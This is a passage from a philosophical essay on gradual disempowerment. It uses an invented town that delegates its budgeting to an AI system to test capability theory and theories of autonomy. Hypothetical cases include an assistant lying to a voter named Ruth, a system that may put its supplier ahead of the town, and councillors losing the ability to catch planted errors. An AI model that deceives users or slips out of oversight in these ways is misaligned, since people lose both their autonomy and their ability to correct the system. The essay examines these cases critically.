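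The philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further than Sen and listed ten capabilities that every government should guarantee up to a minimum level. They are life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of one's senses and imagination, emotions, practical reason, affiliation, concern for other species, play, and control over one's environment. Practical reason means being able to form an idea of a good life and think critically about one's plans. Control over one's environment has a political part, being able to "participate effectively in political choices that govern one's life", and a material part, which includes holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

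According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Nussbaum especially emphasizes the capabilities of practical reason and affiliation because they run through all the others. Kulveit and colleagues compare people under extreme economic disempowerment to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Such people might be well nourished, but on Nussbaum's view they would not be living in a fully human way.

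### What the town can still do

By the sixtieth year, the town's residents still have some capabilities, have others only formally, and have lost a few that nobody was using.

| Capability | Position in the sixtieth year | Does it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving around, playing and seeing friends | The roads are good and taxes are low | Yes |
| Planning one's own life | Nobody tells residents how to live | Yes |
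| Criticising the council | Anyone can read the minutes and speak up | Yes, though the council can do less in response |
| Changing the town's direction by voting | A new council would choose from the same system's options | Mostly on paper |
| Cancelling the AI contract | A simple majority could do it, but nobody could draft the next budget | On paper |
| Working as a drafting officer | The posts have gone and nobody can train new officers | No, though nobody has applied |
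| Choosing a school site the system has discarded | Councillors never learn that it existed | No, and nobody knows |

It is harder to say whether councillors can still reject a recommendation. They haven't rejected one for eleven years, but they might have agreed with every one. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that functionings are almost always easier to observe than capabilities, and the minutes record only what councillors did. The town could find out by holding a drill every few years. The council would draft one department's budget without the system, by the usual deadline, and outside accountants would judge whether it was usable.

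Even a successful drill could mislead if the council relied on borrowed staff. Some capabilities are available to each person only as long as others don't use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a couple with a baby, where either parent could take a demanding job, but not both. Suppose 100 towns depend on AI systems to draft their budgets, only 15 drafting officers are left in the region, and each budget needs five of them. Any one town could cancel its AI contract, so a researcher who examined the towns separately would conclude that all 100 could, but only three could do so in the same year.

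Counting individuals has a similar problem. Suppose that in the first year the town had full control of its affairs and each of its 40,000 residents had an equal share of 0.0025%. If the town now has no control, each resident has lost a share too small to notice, but together they have lost all control over the town's affairs. They are still equal, so comparing residents with each other wouldn't reveal the loss either.

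The economist Charles Gore objected in 1997 that Sen values social arrangements only for what they do for individuals, although some goods, such as a shared language or a political structure, belong to a group. Sen replies that such goods can be part of the lives people have reason to value, but that the value of these goods depends on what the people concerned choose on reflection. If speakers of a minority language decide they don't value it, nobody should keep it going against their wishes. By the same reasoning, if all the residents thought as carefully as the doctor and agreed with her, it would not be wrong for the town to give up its control.

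### When AI improves almost everything else

Suppose the AI system does far more for the town than mend roads. Residents live longer, children learn faster, and people with disabilities can go wherever they like. The town is better off on nearly every item of Nussbaum's list and has lost only collective control.

Sen would not assign a single correct weight to each capability. He thinks people can often agree on a ranking even when they disagree about the weights. Suppose the other capabilities together gain 3 points and collective control loses 5. One resident gives control a fifth of the total weight, and another gives it half:

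0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4

0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5 = −1

The first thinks the town is better off and the second thinks it is worse off, so Sen's method gives no answer. If control had fallen by only 2 points, the results would be 2 and 0.5, so both would call the change an improvement.

Nussbaum doesn't allow this kind of trade. A shortfall in any of the ten capabilities is an injustice, however much people gain in the others. By that standard, the town's situation is clearly unjust. The case is harder if refusing the system would leave some residents without adequate health care, because every choice then leaves somebody with a shortfall. Nussbaum calls such choices tragic. Her theory explains why the town should regret either choice, but it is less help in deciding between them.

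Both calculations treat control as one good among several, but control also protects the others. The philosopher John Alexander argues that a capability is incomplete if it depends on other people's goodwill. A disabled woman whose friends always drive her around can travel, but she is less free than someone with a legal right to transport. The town's residents depend on the system for all its services in the same way that she depends on her friends for rides.

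The protection may be worth a great deal even if the system is very reliable. Suppose the system has a 2% chance each year of starting to put its supplier's interests ahead of the town's. If the council can notice this and correct it within a year, residents can expect about one bad year in fifty. If nobody can correct it, the chance that it has gone wrong by the fiftieth year is 64%, and residents can expect about 19 bad years over that period.

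This argument weakens as the system becomes more trustworthy. If the system could never go wrong, control could matter only for its own sake. Sen gives some reason to think it does. He distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which is her role in judging what matters and acting on it. Wells (2013), in *Reasoning about Development*, illustrates the difference with Gandhi's 1932 fast against a British plan for separate constituencies for untouchables. The fast harmed Gandhi's well-being, but he was pursuing something he cared about more. The town's residents have gained in well-being and lost much of their agency. Whether that is a bad exchange depends partly on what they wanted to do together. They have lost less if they only ever wanted good roads than if they had plans of their own for the town.

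### Who decides what counts

Whether the town has suffered an important loss depends on whether collective control belongs on the list of capabilities that matter. Nussbaum includes it on hers. She defends her list mainly by appealing to our considered sense of what a dignified life requires, and gives less weight to what people want once they are informed. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) accepts that the list includes things many women have not actually wanted for themselves. Part of her answer is that governments should guarantee capabilities and leave people free not to use them.

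That answer works well for voting or religion but less well for collective control. A woman who hasn't voted for thirty years can still vote tomorrow, but if nobody in a town has drafted a budget for thirty years, nobody there will be able to. To preserve the capability, the town has to pay some people to keep drafting budgets, even if every resident would rather spend the money on something else.

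The way Nussbaum (2014) explains her list creates another difficulty. She says that we come to understand why bodily integrity needs legal protection by looking at how sexual violence blights women's lives. The town has no blighted lives, so the case for political control has to rest on places where people without it suffered. Someone in a comfortable AI-run society could reply that her own society is different.

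Critics have also doubted that the list is as universal as Nussbaum claims. Frances Stewart thought it might reflect the values of a typical American liberal, and Susan Okin found it suspicious that the list had hardly changed after years of cross-cultural discussion. Kulveit and colleagues similarly write that the modern Western view of individual freedom as a central source of meaning would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many past cultures.

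Sen refuses to write a fixed list of capabilities because he wants the people concerned to decide through public reasoning, meaning open discussion and democratic procedures. Jansson (2015) points out in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that this isn't neutral, because Sen assumes that deliberation is valuable before anyone has deliberated about it. That assumption may be an advantage here. If a society's list is legitimate only because people reasoned about it together, the society needs at least enough collective control for them to remain able to do so.

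AI could also change public reasoning itself. In the sixtieth year, residents might hold a careful public debate and leave control of the budget off their list. But the system may have written the summaries they read and chosen the alternatives they discussed, and none of them has known a council that worked differently. Their decision could be right, but their debate would be weak evidence that it was. Sen recommends consulting distant people who don't share a society's habits, an idea he takes from Adam Smith. That would help one town, but it wouldn't help if everyone in the world had made the same change.

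In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader offers a third approach, which she calls deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it relies on a standard of basic flourishing that doesn't depend on what each person wants. It is deliberative because people from different cultures should work out that standard together, and because an outsider who suspects a harmful preference has to investigate it with the people who hold it.

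Khader treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, people formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and they would probably change it in better conditions. Suspicion is only a reason to inquire further, so someone looking into the shopkeeper's indifference would ask what he gets out of it. He might say that he once went to a planning meeting, found that the council had nothing left to decide, and didn't go back. In that case he made a sensible choice about his time, and the town could give its meetings something to decide before trying to persuade him to care.

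Khader's approach is probably the best of the three for finding out what an individual's acceptance means. It doesn't assume that a contented person is confused, though it doesn't settle the charge of paternalism. But Khader designed it for people in serious deprivation, and the shopkeeper is well fed, safe and busy. His preference becomes suspect only if having a say in the town's affairs is part of basic flourishing, which is disputed.

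The approaches can support each other. The town could hold Sen's public debate in the first year, while residents still had officers to question, and record the list with their reasons. Later generations could remove an item, but they would have to respond to those reasons first. Khader's inquiry would help show why they wanted to remove it.

### Measuring influence without asking how people feel

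A list is more useful if someone can check it. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence that do not depend on satisfaction, though each could miss a loss like the town's.

| Proposed measure | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Production moving from people to AI | Cheap systems with great influence |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Open delegation | Decisions people approve after AI has narrowed the options |
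| Share of widely consumed culture made mainly by people | AI replacing writers and musicians | AI choosing which human work anyone sees |
| Complexity of legislation | Laws that people can't follow | A short law that hands everything to a system |
| How far elections and other democratic mechanisms affect outcomes | Votes that no longer matter | Voters whose wishes have changed to match the outcome |

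AI's share of GDP measures money, and an AI system can have a lot of influence while costing very little. Suppose the drafting officers cost the town 2 million dollars a year and the system that replaced them costs 20,000. The system does all the drafting for a hundredth of what the officers cost. If competition makes AI cheaper still, its share of GDP could fall while its influence grows. The share could also be high in an economy that people direct closely. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to count AI separately from labour and capital, but that would be hard because income from AI usually reaches its owners as profit.

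If someone measured the share of major decisions made by AI in councils, the town's figure would be zero, because its councillors vote on everything. Counting how often they reject a recommendation is better, but a low count could mean either that the system is good or that nobody is checking. Auditors could find out which by secretly adding a serious error to a few recommendations each year and seeing whether anyone objected. If nobody did, the auditors would stop the vote. If councillors caught 16 out of 20 errors in the tenth year and two in the sixtieth, they would have lost much of their ability to catch serious errors, even if every genuine recommendation had been excellent.

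The human share of cultural production is hard to measure because people and AI often work on the same song or article. It also depends on whether researchers count works or the hours audiences spend on them. AI might make 95% of all songs while people spend 80% of their listening time on human ones. Even then, the musicians might be writing to suit the AI system that recommends songs. Kulveit and colleagues expect some creators to cater to AI audiences, much as they now cater to recommendation algorithms.

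The effect of democratic mechanisms is closest to Nussbaum's political capability, but researchers disagree about how to measure that effect even without AI. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy from 1981 to 2002. They found that ordinary citizens' preferences had almost no effect after controlling for the preferences of rich people and interest groups. J. Alexander Branham and colleagues (2017) replied that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of these proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed.

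### Which starting point to use

If Gilens and Page are even partly right, the influence people have today is a poor standard for how much they should have. Kulveit and colleagues say they are not claiming that present institutions are just. A fixed baseline keeps the standard from falling as memories fade, but it can also make an unfair distribution of influence look worth protecting.

In Britain, for example, only men could vote for Parliament in 1900. After women gained the vote on equal terms in 1928, they made up just over half the electorate, so men's share of the vote had fallen by more than half. This was not unjust to men, because they had never been entitled to all of it. Similarly, some of the influence lost in the town had belonged to the council's friends, and nobody needs to restore it.

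But women gained what men lost. When influence passes to AI systems, people as a whole may end up with less. It would be natural to measure the total that people still hold, but this can favour the wrong outcome. Suppose we could measure influence in units, and compare two futures with the present:

| | Richest tenth | Everyone else | AI systems | Total held by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
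| Future A | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Future B | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

People have more influence in total in Future B, but nine-tenths of them have none. In Future A, most people have as much as before. An indicator of human influence should therefore report how much each group has, as well as the total.

Judging loss against a minimum level of capability for everyone avoids treating the present as ideal. Elizabeth Anderson argues that people are entitled to the capabilities they need to function as equal citizens of a democracy. Nussbaum sets the minimum so high that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no country yet meets it. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where human influence would become critically low. A minimum for each person wouldn't settle that, since every resident could have an equal vote in a council that controlled nothing. The council would need a minimum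 too, such as being able to draft a budget and consider options the AI system had not proposed.

Detecting change still requires the fixed baseline. Records from the first year would show that the council could once draft its own budget. The minimum would then help people judge what had gone wrong and when. If the first council listened only to its friends, other residents were below the minimum before the town bought the system.

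## Whether preferences formed under AI influence are people's own

If the town's residents don't want their council's old powers back, that is normally a good reason to leave the arrangement alone, but how good depends partly on whether the preference is really their own. Enoch (2020) argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that consent matters because autonomy does, and compares an autonomous person to the author of her own life story. He also thinks everyone should be suspicious of consent, since circumstances have usually shaped what people want before anyone asks them.

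Philosophers disagree about what makes a preference someone's own. Four hypothetical residents help show where their theories differ. All four vote in local elections for whichever candidate an AI assistant recommends, and say they would rather not choose for themselves.

- Ruth used to choose her own candidates. The assistant told her, falsely, that her votes had helped to close the town's clinic, and she lost confidence in her judgement.
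- Omar compared his own choices with the assistant's over five elections, read what its critics said, and decided that it chose better.
- Lena used to follow council politics. Over eight years a news app gradually replaced its council stories with others that kept her reading for longer, and she now finds politics dull.
- Ida is Omar's granddaughter. Everyone she grew up with follows an assistant's recommendations, and she has never thought of doing anything else.

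### Endorsing a preference on reflection

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of that want. If she smokes anyway, the desire she acts on isn't fully her own. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt's view that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt was discussing responsibility, but the same approach, applied to autonomy, would count all four residents' preferences as their own, provided they endorse them.

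That is hard to accept in Ruth's case. Gerald Dworkin also thought autonomy involved reflecting on one's desires and accepting them or trying to change them, but he added that this reflection must be free from influences that subvert it, such as hypnosis and manipulation. He called this condition procedural independence, and the assistant's lie violated it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists "unacceptable social conditioning" among these influences. This might cover Ida's upbringing, but someone would still have to decide which conditioning is unacceptable.

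Endorsement can also give too much authority to what a person has learned from others. Marilyn Friedman described a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. A theory that favours higher-order wishes implies that she should suppress the rebellious desire. Colburn (2011) replies in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that her wish to be obedient may be a reaction to having few options in a chauvinistic society.

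In John Christman's theory, the person judges the history of her own preference. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) summarises two versions. In 1991 Christman asked whether she approved of how the preference developed, or would have approved, without being irrational or lacking self-awareness. He later asked whether she would feel alienated from the preference after sustained reflection on its origins. Ruth would reject hers as soon as she learned about the lie. Lena might be angry with the app or grateful to it. Ida would probably say everyone gets habits from their family.

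But Ida would be judging her upbringing by the values it gave her. Weimer makes a similar objection to Christman's later test. Two people with identical minds would react identically to the history of their preferences, even if someone had brainwashed one of them.

### Same values, different history

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known case of this kind. Ann is a philosopher who has come to value her work above almost everything else. Beth is equally talented but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he has brainwashers erase her values overnight and give her Ann's. The next morning, both women devote themselves to their work without reservation.

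Any test that examines only Ann's and Beth's present minds must give the same result for both. Yet Ann's values seem to be her own in a way that Beth's aren't. This is the main argument for a historical theory of autonomy, according to which a preference is a person's own only if she formed it in an acceptable way.

On Mele's account, Beth's new values aren't authentically hers because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to assess and revise her values and left her unable in practice to shed the new ones. He also thinks autonomy requires beliefs good enough for informed deliberation, and Ruth lacks such beliefs.

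Lena's case is harder, because she chose everything she read and nobody changed her overnight. The speed of a change shouldn't matter in itself. A slow change usually gives people more chances to notice and resist it, but a reader who loses one council story a month may get hardly any.

Whether a preference is someone's own also depends on how the AI system persuaded her. If it gave her accurate information, she used her own judgement in changing her mind. But she may be in Ruth's position if she was persuaded by false claims, as some participants were in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

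### Causes that have to stay hidden

Colburn's test is whether a preference has a covert explanation, one that would stop explaining the preference if the person knew about it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp about a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. A woman in the audience wants ice cream and thinks she wants it because it is good. If she found out about the adverts, she would either disown the desire or find her own reasons for it, so the adverts alone would no longer explain what she wanted.

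Colburn does not require people to know where all their preferences come from, since a cause isn't covert merely because someone hasn't noticed it. Elster's fox fails the test because he couldn't go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach. Someone can still meet the test after adapting to her circumstances if she deliberately learned to want what she can have.

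Ruth fails too, because the lie works only while she doesn't know it is one. Ida probably passes, since she could say that she likes following the assistant because she grew up with it, and still like it for that reason. The app's influence on Lena was not covert if she could find out what it did and remain bored by politics for the same reason. It was covert if she is bored only because she thinks the council has become trivial, and would stop thinking so once she knew what the app did.

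According to *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn, 2015), the test also implies that satisfying a preference makes someone's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn has not established that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. Some are harmless. A man might play the violin because he envies his brother, and stop out of embarrassment if he realised it, but it would be odd to say that his years of playing had added nothing to his life.

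### Preferences shaped by injustice

Enoch discusses a woman who goes hungry so that her husband can eat far more than he needs. She fully endorses this and has no wish to live differently. She therefore counts as autonomous under a theory that relies on her own reflection, and under such a theory the most thorough oppression would go undetected.

Enoch attributes this to an injustice to her that has shaped what she wants. The ordinary fox has suffered no injustice, so his new preference isn't defective in this way. It would be defective if Aesop had wrongly taken grapes that belonged to the fox and the fox had then stopped wanting them.

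Enoch holds that a preference can be a person's own even when there is an injustice in its history. He imagines being kidnapped and held for years in a room with a piano, where he comes to love playing. If he still loves it after his release, the preference is his own, because the injustice of the kidnapping is incidental to it. Autonomy also comes in degrees on his account, and a preference is less autonomous if the injustice was more serious or played a larger part in forming it.

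The assistant wronged Ruth by lying to her. Whether the app's makers wronged Lena depends on what they owed her, such as an explanation of what the app was designed to do. Enoch could fault Ida's preference only if she was owed something she didn't get, perhaps an education that prepared her to judge candidates. It would be circular to say that the injustice was making this preference less autonomous. A lie told to Ida's grandparents would not normally count either, since the injustice has to be towards Ida herself.

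There may also be no obvious wrongdoer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, separately from malicious use and malfunctions. If nobody lied to Ida or coerced her, Enoch's theory gives grounds to fault her preference only if the social arrangement itself is unjust to her.

Pettigrew (2024) explains in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* that, on Enoch's view, actions based on such preferences lack the usual protection against interference. Enoch thinks they keep some protection, however. He distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from sovereignty, which means having the last word. Taking the assistant away from Ida would still violate her sovereignty, even if an injustice had shaped her wish to keep it.

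Enoch allows that people can make a preference their own later. Ida might learn what she had missed, understand how this had affected her, and still decide to go on delegating. But her motives for that decision would have to be free of the same defect, which is hard to establish if her upbringing shaped them too.

### Circumstances that leave no room for self-rule

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, feminist philosophers often call their theories of autonomy "relational" to contrast them with theories that seem to treat people as isolated individuals. Marina Oshana goes furthest by making autonomy depend on a person's actual position in society. A contented slave isn't autonomous on her view, even if he chose slavery, because someone else controls his life.

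Natalie Stoljar looks at the norms people have absorbed. If a woman takes risks with contraception because she has learned that respectable women don't plan for sex, Stoljar would say her preference isn't autonomous, however carefully she has thought about it.

On Oshana's theory, Omar would not be autonomous if he later became unable to vote without the assistant, despite his careful choice. He would then be in the same position as Ida, who was born into it. Critics of such theories reply that people in oppressive circumstances still bargain, resist and make real choices, and that denying their autonomy invites others to decide for them.

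### Verdicts on the four residents

These philosophers did not discuss the four residents, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their theories.

| Theory | Ruth, deceived | Omar, chose to delegate | Lena, drifted | Ida, grew up delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Her own, if she endorses it | His own | Her own, if she endorses it | Her own, if she endorses it |
| Dworkin | Not her own | His own | Depends on whether the app manipulated her | Her own, unless her conditioning was unacceptable |
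| Christman | Not her own | His own | Depends on how she reacts to its history | Probably her own |
| Mele | Not her own | His own | Probably her own, if she could regain her interest | Probably her own |
| Colburn | Not her own | His own | Depends on whether the cause has to stay hidden | Probably her own |
| Enoch | Not fully her own | His own | Depends on whether the app wronged her | Depends on whether she was denied something she was owed |
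| Oshana | Not autonomous if she can't take the decision back | Autonomous while he can take it back | Autonomous while she can take it back | Autonomous only if she has a real chance to choose for herself |
| Stoljar | Depends on whether the lie relied on an oppressive norm | His own | Probably her own | Not her own if she learned that people like her are unfit to choose |

### Why the grandchild is harder to fault

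Christman, Mele and Colburn all find it easier to object to Ruth's preference than to Ida's, because Ruth had views of her own that the assistant undermined, while Ida had no earlier views about voting.

Mele (2025) accepts a related limit in his work on moral responsibility. His strongest cases involve adults who had built up a stable set of values before manipulators reversed it, and small children haven't had time to do that. But he still thinks history matters for children. He imagines a kind little boy, Mickey. Manipulators implant a nasty boy's values in him overnight. Mickey then gleefully does something unkind, and Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him.

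The philosopher Michael McKenna objects that every child's first values are a matter of luck, so it shouldn't matter how the child got them. Mele replies that Mickey had already influenced his own values a little by learning from what he did. The new values were also very different from his old ones, and without the manipulators he would have been very unlikely to behave so badly. This reply doesn't help with Ida, because her parents gave her the only values she has had.

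Suppose Tom's parents taught him that citizens should choose their own candidates. He didn't consent to his upbringing either, and he would also endorse it if asked. If the lack of consent meant that Ida's preference wasn't her own, Tom's wouldn't be his either. A historical theory therefore needs some other difference between them.

Upbringing can still undermine consent. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a patient who agrees to risky surgery because novels, schools and parents have all taught her that only productive lives are valuable. Her consent seems less than fully effective. But if the same society had taught her just as insistently that it is good to be able to walk, and she had agreed to surgery for that reason, few people would doubt her consent. Both messages are equally pervasive, so the original case seems troubling because its message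 is false or wrongs her.

### Meeting alternatives and changing one's mind

Perhaps Ida's preference would be her own if she had grown up with real alternatives. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, judges autonomy by the options available to a person rather than by which one she prefers. This test treats Ida and Tom alike, since each could learn how the other votes, and it avoids telling Ida that she wants the wrong thing.

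The town could measure how much trying the alternative changes what children want. Suppose 95% of children from families like Ida's want to follow an assistant, compared with 20% from families like Tom's. Each group then tries the other way for two elections. If the figures become 60% and 50%, the gap has fallen from 75 points to 10, and upbringing explains much less of what the children want. If they become 93% and 25%, trying the alternative has made little difference.

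A smaller gap would not by itself show that the preferences were now the children's own, since two groups who tried heroin might also end up wanting the same thing. Someone would still have to judge whether trying the assistant had informed Tom's friends or merely made them dependent on it.

Another reply is that Ida's preference is her own as long as she can revise it. Mele's example of Alice, an addiction researcher, supports this. Alice deliberately becomes addicted to heroin to study its effects, then decides the addiction is too dangerous but can't get rid of the desire. She formed the desire autonomously but no longer has it autonomously. The same could happen to Omar if he decided to choose for himself again but couldn't stop craving the assistant's reassurance.

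The condition Mele drew from Alice's case is too weak to help with Ida. Someone violates it only if she rationally decides she should shed a desire but is unable to. Ida would meet it because she never considers giving up the assistant. Weimer points out that people tend to criticise themselves on the basis of values central to their identity, so they seldom criticise those values. Ida may think hard about which assistant to trust without asking whether she should have one.

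### Khader's objection

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009) uses examples from development work to argue against procedural theories like these, which test how people form or hold their preferences. Khader argues that they identify the wrong preferences as adaptive and give public institutions poor guidance on which preferences to question. The hungry wife passes a test of endorsement, while someone who has never reflected on why she likes her mother's cooking could fail a strict test of reflection. Khader concludes that we need a theory of the good, which a list of basic capabilities could provide.

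Omar's and Ida's different histories matter much less under a theory of the good. If having a say in public decisions is part of a good life, both their preferences deserve a closer look, even though Omar's passes every historical test. If it isn't, neither preference does, and objecting to Ida's upbringing might be a mistake that Khader warns against in her 2011 book, "confusing difference with deprivation" (quoted in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

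Khader seems right that institutions can't decide which preferences to investigate without some view of what is good for people. But we can't use that view to determine whether a preference is someone's own. Enoch points out that people can use unjust means to give someone better preferences. If a company secretly manipulated Ida into wanting to choose her own candidates, the new preference might well be better for her, but it would be less her own than the one she grew up with.

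## Judging a change from before it and from after it

Ida's wish to follow an AI assistant's advice on how to vote may be entirely her own. She would still disagree with many people who lived in the town before it bought its AI system, because she doesn't share their values. Anyone judging whether the town is now better or worse off has to decide whose values to use.

Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes the same problem in one man's life. He put off having children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. Eventually he had a child, became as boring as he had feared, and was happy. He had not wanted to acquire a parent's desires, but once he had them he approved of the person he had become. She asks whether he chose rightly, and who is answering that question "and on whose behalf".

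### Changes that alter the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences like this transformative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, they teach people something they could not have learned any other way and change people's central preferences and goals.

Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it. They love it and say that a mere human can't understand what it is like. You can't compare the two lives, because you have lived only one of them. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle whether you should do it either, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

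Chang argues in *Transformative Choices* that cases like Paul's raise no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. For instance, you could choose by the values you have now. But even if that is the right way to choose, it doesn't tell us whether to accept your opinion from before the choice changed you or your opinion from after.

Such changes can happen slowly. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit contrasts deliberate life-changing choices with drifting, and in *Expanding transformative experience*, Carel and Kidd (2019) argue that many transformative experiences build up over long periods. Gradual disempowerment would mostly be drifting. The invented town made one obvious choice when it bought the system, and many small ones afterwards.

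The new father could at least remember his old self. Over sixty years, though, most of the people who live with a change aren't the ones who made it, and many of the residents who chose the system die before they can see how it turned out. People may also be entitled to take risks with their own future values that they aren't entitled to take with their grandchildren's.

### What later people know

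People who come later know what it is like to live with the result. Residents in the first year could only imagine it, and they might have feared things that never happened, as people without a disability often do when they imagine having one.

*"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) starts with an ordinary case where the later view seems the right guide. One evening Harman was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, so she concluded that she should work.

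We might defend this reasoning with a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. If someone reasonably expects that they will later prefer something, that the preference will be reasonable, and that they will be no worse placed to judge than they are now, they should prefer it already. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because a future self with better evidence is a kind of expert. If we extend the principle for desires across generations, residents who could foresee that their grandchildren would reasonably approve of the AI system should have approved of it themselves.

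### Being glad of a mistake

Harman rejects Reflection for Desires, using the example of a fourteen-year-old who has decided to have a baby. The girl can predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it. The principle implies that she is right to want to conceive now. But if she waited, her life would go much better and she would be a better mother.

Harman thinks love need not distort the girl's judgement. Once she is a mother, she can see that waiting would have been better and still reasonably prefer a world that contains her child. Before she conceived, she had no child to love, so she had no such reason to prefer having one then to waiting. What it is reasonable to prefer can depend on whom we love, whereas beliefs should match the truth, which stays the same.

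How glad people are after a change doesn't show whether it was wise, either. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would leave the whole family worse off. If she has one, she will be passionately glad of it, while if she doesn't, she will be mildly glad to have been sensible. Her stronger feelings about the child would not make having it the wiser choice. Likewise, great enthusiasm for the AI system in a survey of later residents would not show that buying it had been a good idea.

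Harman's most disputed example concerns parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. She thinks hearing would have been better for him, but that the parents will later be reasonable not to wish he were different, because they love the person he has become. Many deaf people deny that hearing would have been better. Her point about the parents doesn't depend on this, because they would be glad of their son whether deafness had made his life better or worse.

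Harman still counts gladness as some evidence unless there is a reason to set it aside, such as that it rests on misleading information, or comes from attachment or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. If the young councillor read the archive and was glad the town had bought the system, her gladness might come only from attachment to a job she loves. The doctor approves partly because she thinks the old council favoured its friends. Harman's argument gives no grounds for dismissing that reason, and someone with no attachment to the present town could check whether it is true.

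The philosopher R. Jay Wallace goes further in *The View from Here* (2013). He argues that people who wholeheartedly affirm something, such as a child or their life's work, are committed to affirming whatever it depended on. The young mother can still think her decision was bad, but she can't, all things considered, wish she had decided differently. Wallace applies this to comfortable people whose projects depend on social injustice. If they affirm their own lives, they are committed to affirming conditions they know are deplorable.

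A resident who met her husband through a job that the AI system created would be in a similar position. Wallace's claim is open to doubt, since a man can treasure a friendship he made in a prison camp without affirming the camp. But if Wallace is even partly right, people will affirm many different pasts, including bad ones, because their present lives depend on those pasts.

### People who exist because of the change

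Some later people owe their existence to the change, as well as their jobs and marriages. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm, who will not face that risk. The child she conceives now could not complain that waiting would have given it a healthier life, because it would not have existed if Deborah had waited.

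This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit explored in 1984, and it arises for whole populations too. An AI system that changes where people work and when they come home also changes who meets whom and when they have children. Sixty years later, few of the town's younger residents would exist if the council had kept its drafting officers. If their lives are worth living, the change has not made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. They also have a reason to be glad of it, because they owe their existence to it.

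The retired councillor was alive before the change, so we can still ask whether it made her life worse. For the younger residents, we can compare the two futures even if different people would live in each. Many philosophers would say that if both futures had the same number of people, the one with worse lives would be worse, even if nobody in it was worse off than they would otherwise have been. On this view, Deborah has a reason to wait, and first-year residents have a reason to care how their descendants live, whoever those descendants turn out to be.

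Gladness at being alive is not a reason to prefer either future, because the people who would have been born in the other one would have been just as glad. It can still distort a survey. Researchers could reduce this distortion by asking younger residents whether a neighbouring town that drafts its own budgets should buy the same system, because the residents' own existence and marriages don't depend on what the neighbours do. Similarly, a woman who had a baby at fourteen and adores him can still advise her niece to wait. The residents' answers would still reflect whatever values they had acquired by growing up with the system.

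### The case for the earlier view, and moral progress

First-year residents knew what they were giving up, and the AI system had not yet shaped their values. Pettigrew paraphrases a story by Parfit that illustrates why such people might distrust those who come later. Pyotr, a young Russian socialist, will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. He has watched other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later he does ask, and Parfit thinks she should refuse.

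Suppose instead that a young slaveholder fears age will make him soft, and makes his wife promise never to let him free his slaves. At sixty he is ashamed of himself and begs her to let them go. Hardly anyone now would want her to keep that promise. The two stories have the same structure, so our different reactions must come from what we think of the men's values, not from which values came first.

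About two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a 1959 referendum opposed letting women vote in national elections, but about two-thirds supported it in a 1971 referendum. Most Swiss people today grew up with the result, and very few want to reverse it. If growing up with a change were enough to discredit people's approval of it, we would have to discount their approval of votes for women.

Moral progress is therefore a counterexample to any rule of trusting the earlier view, though a slightly awkward one, because later people are the ones who call it progress. The town's residents could likewise find their great-grandparents' interest in budget meetings odd and regard their own indifference as an advance.

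But we have better evidence for women's suffrage than people's later approval of it. Swiss women had campaigned for the vote for decades before 1959, so the reform answered an existing complaint. Some of the arguments against it also rested on false claims about women's abilities. A resident who merely finds budgets dull can't offer reasons like these, but the doctor can if the old council really did favour its friends and residents resented it at the time.

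### Weighing the values of different generations

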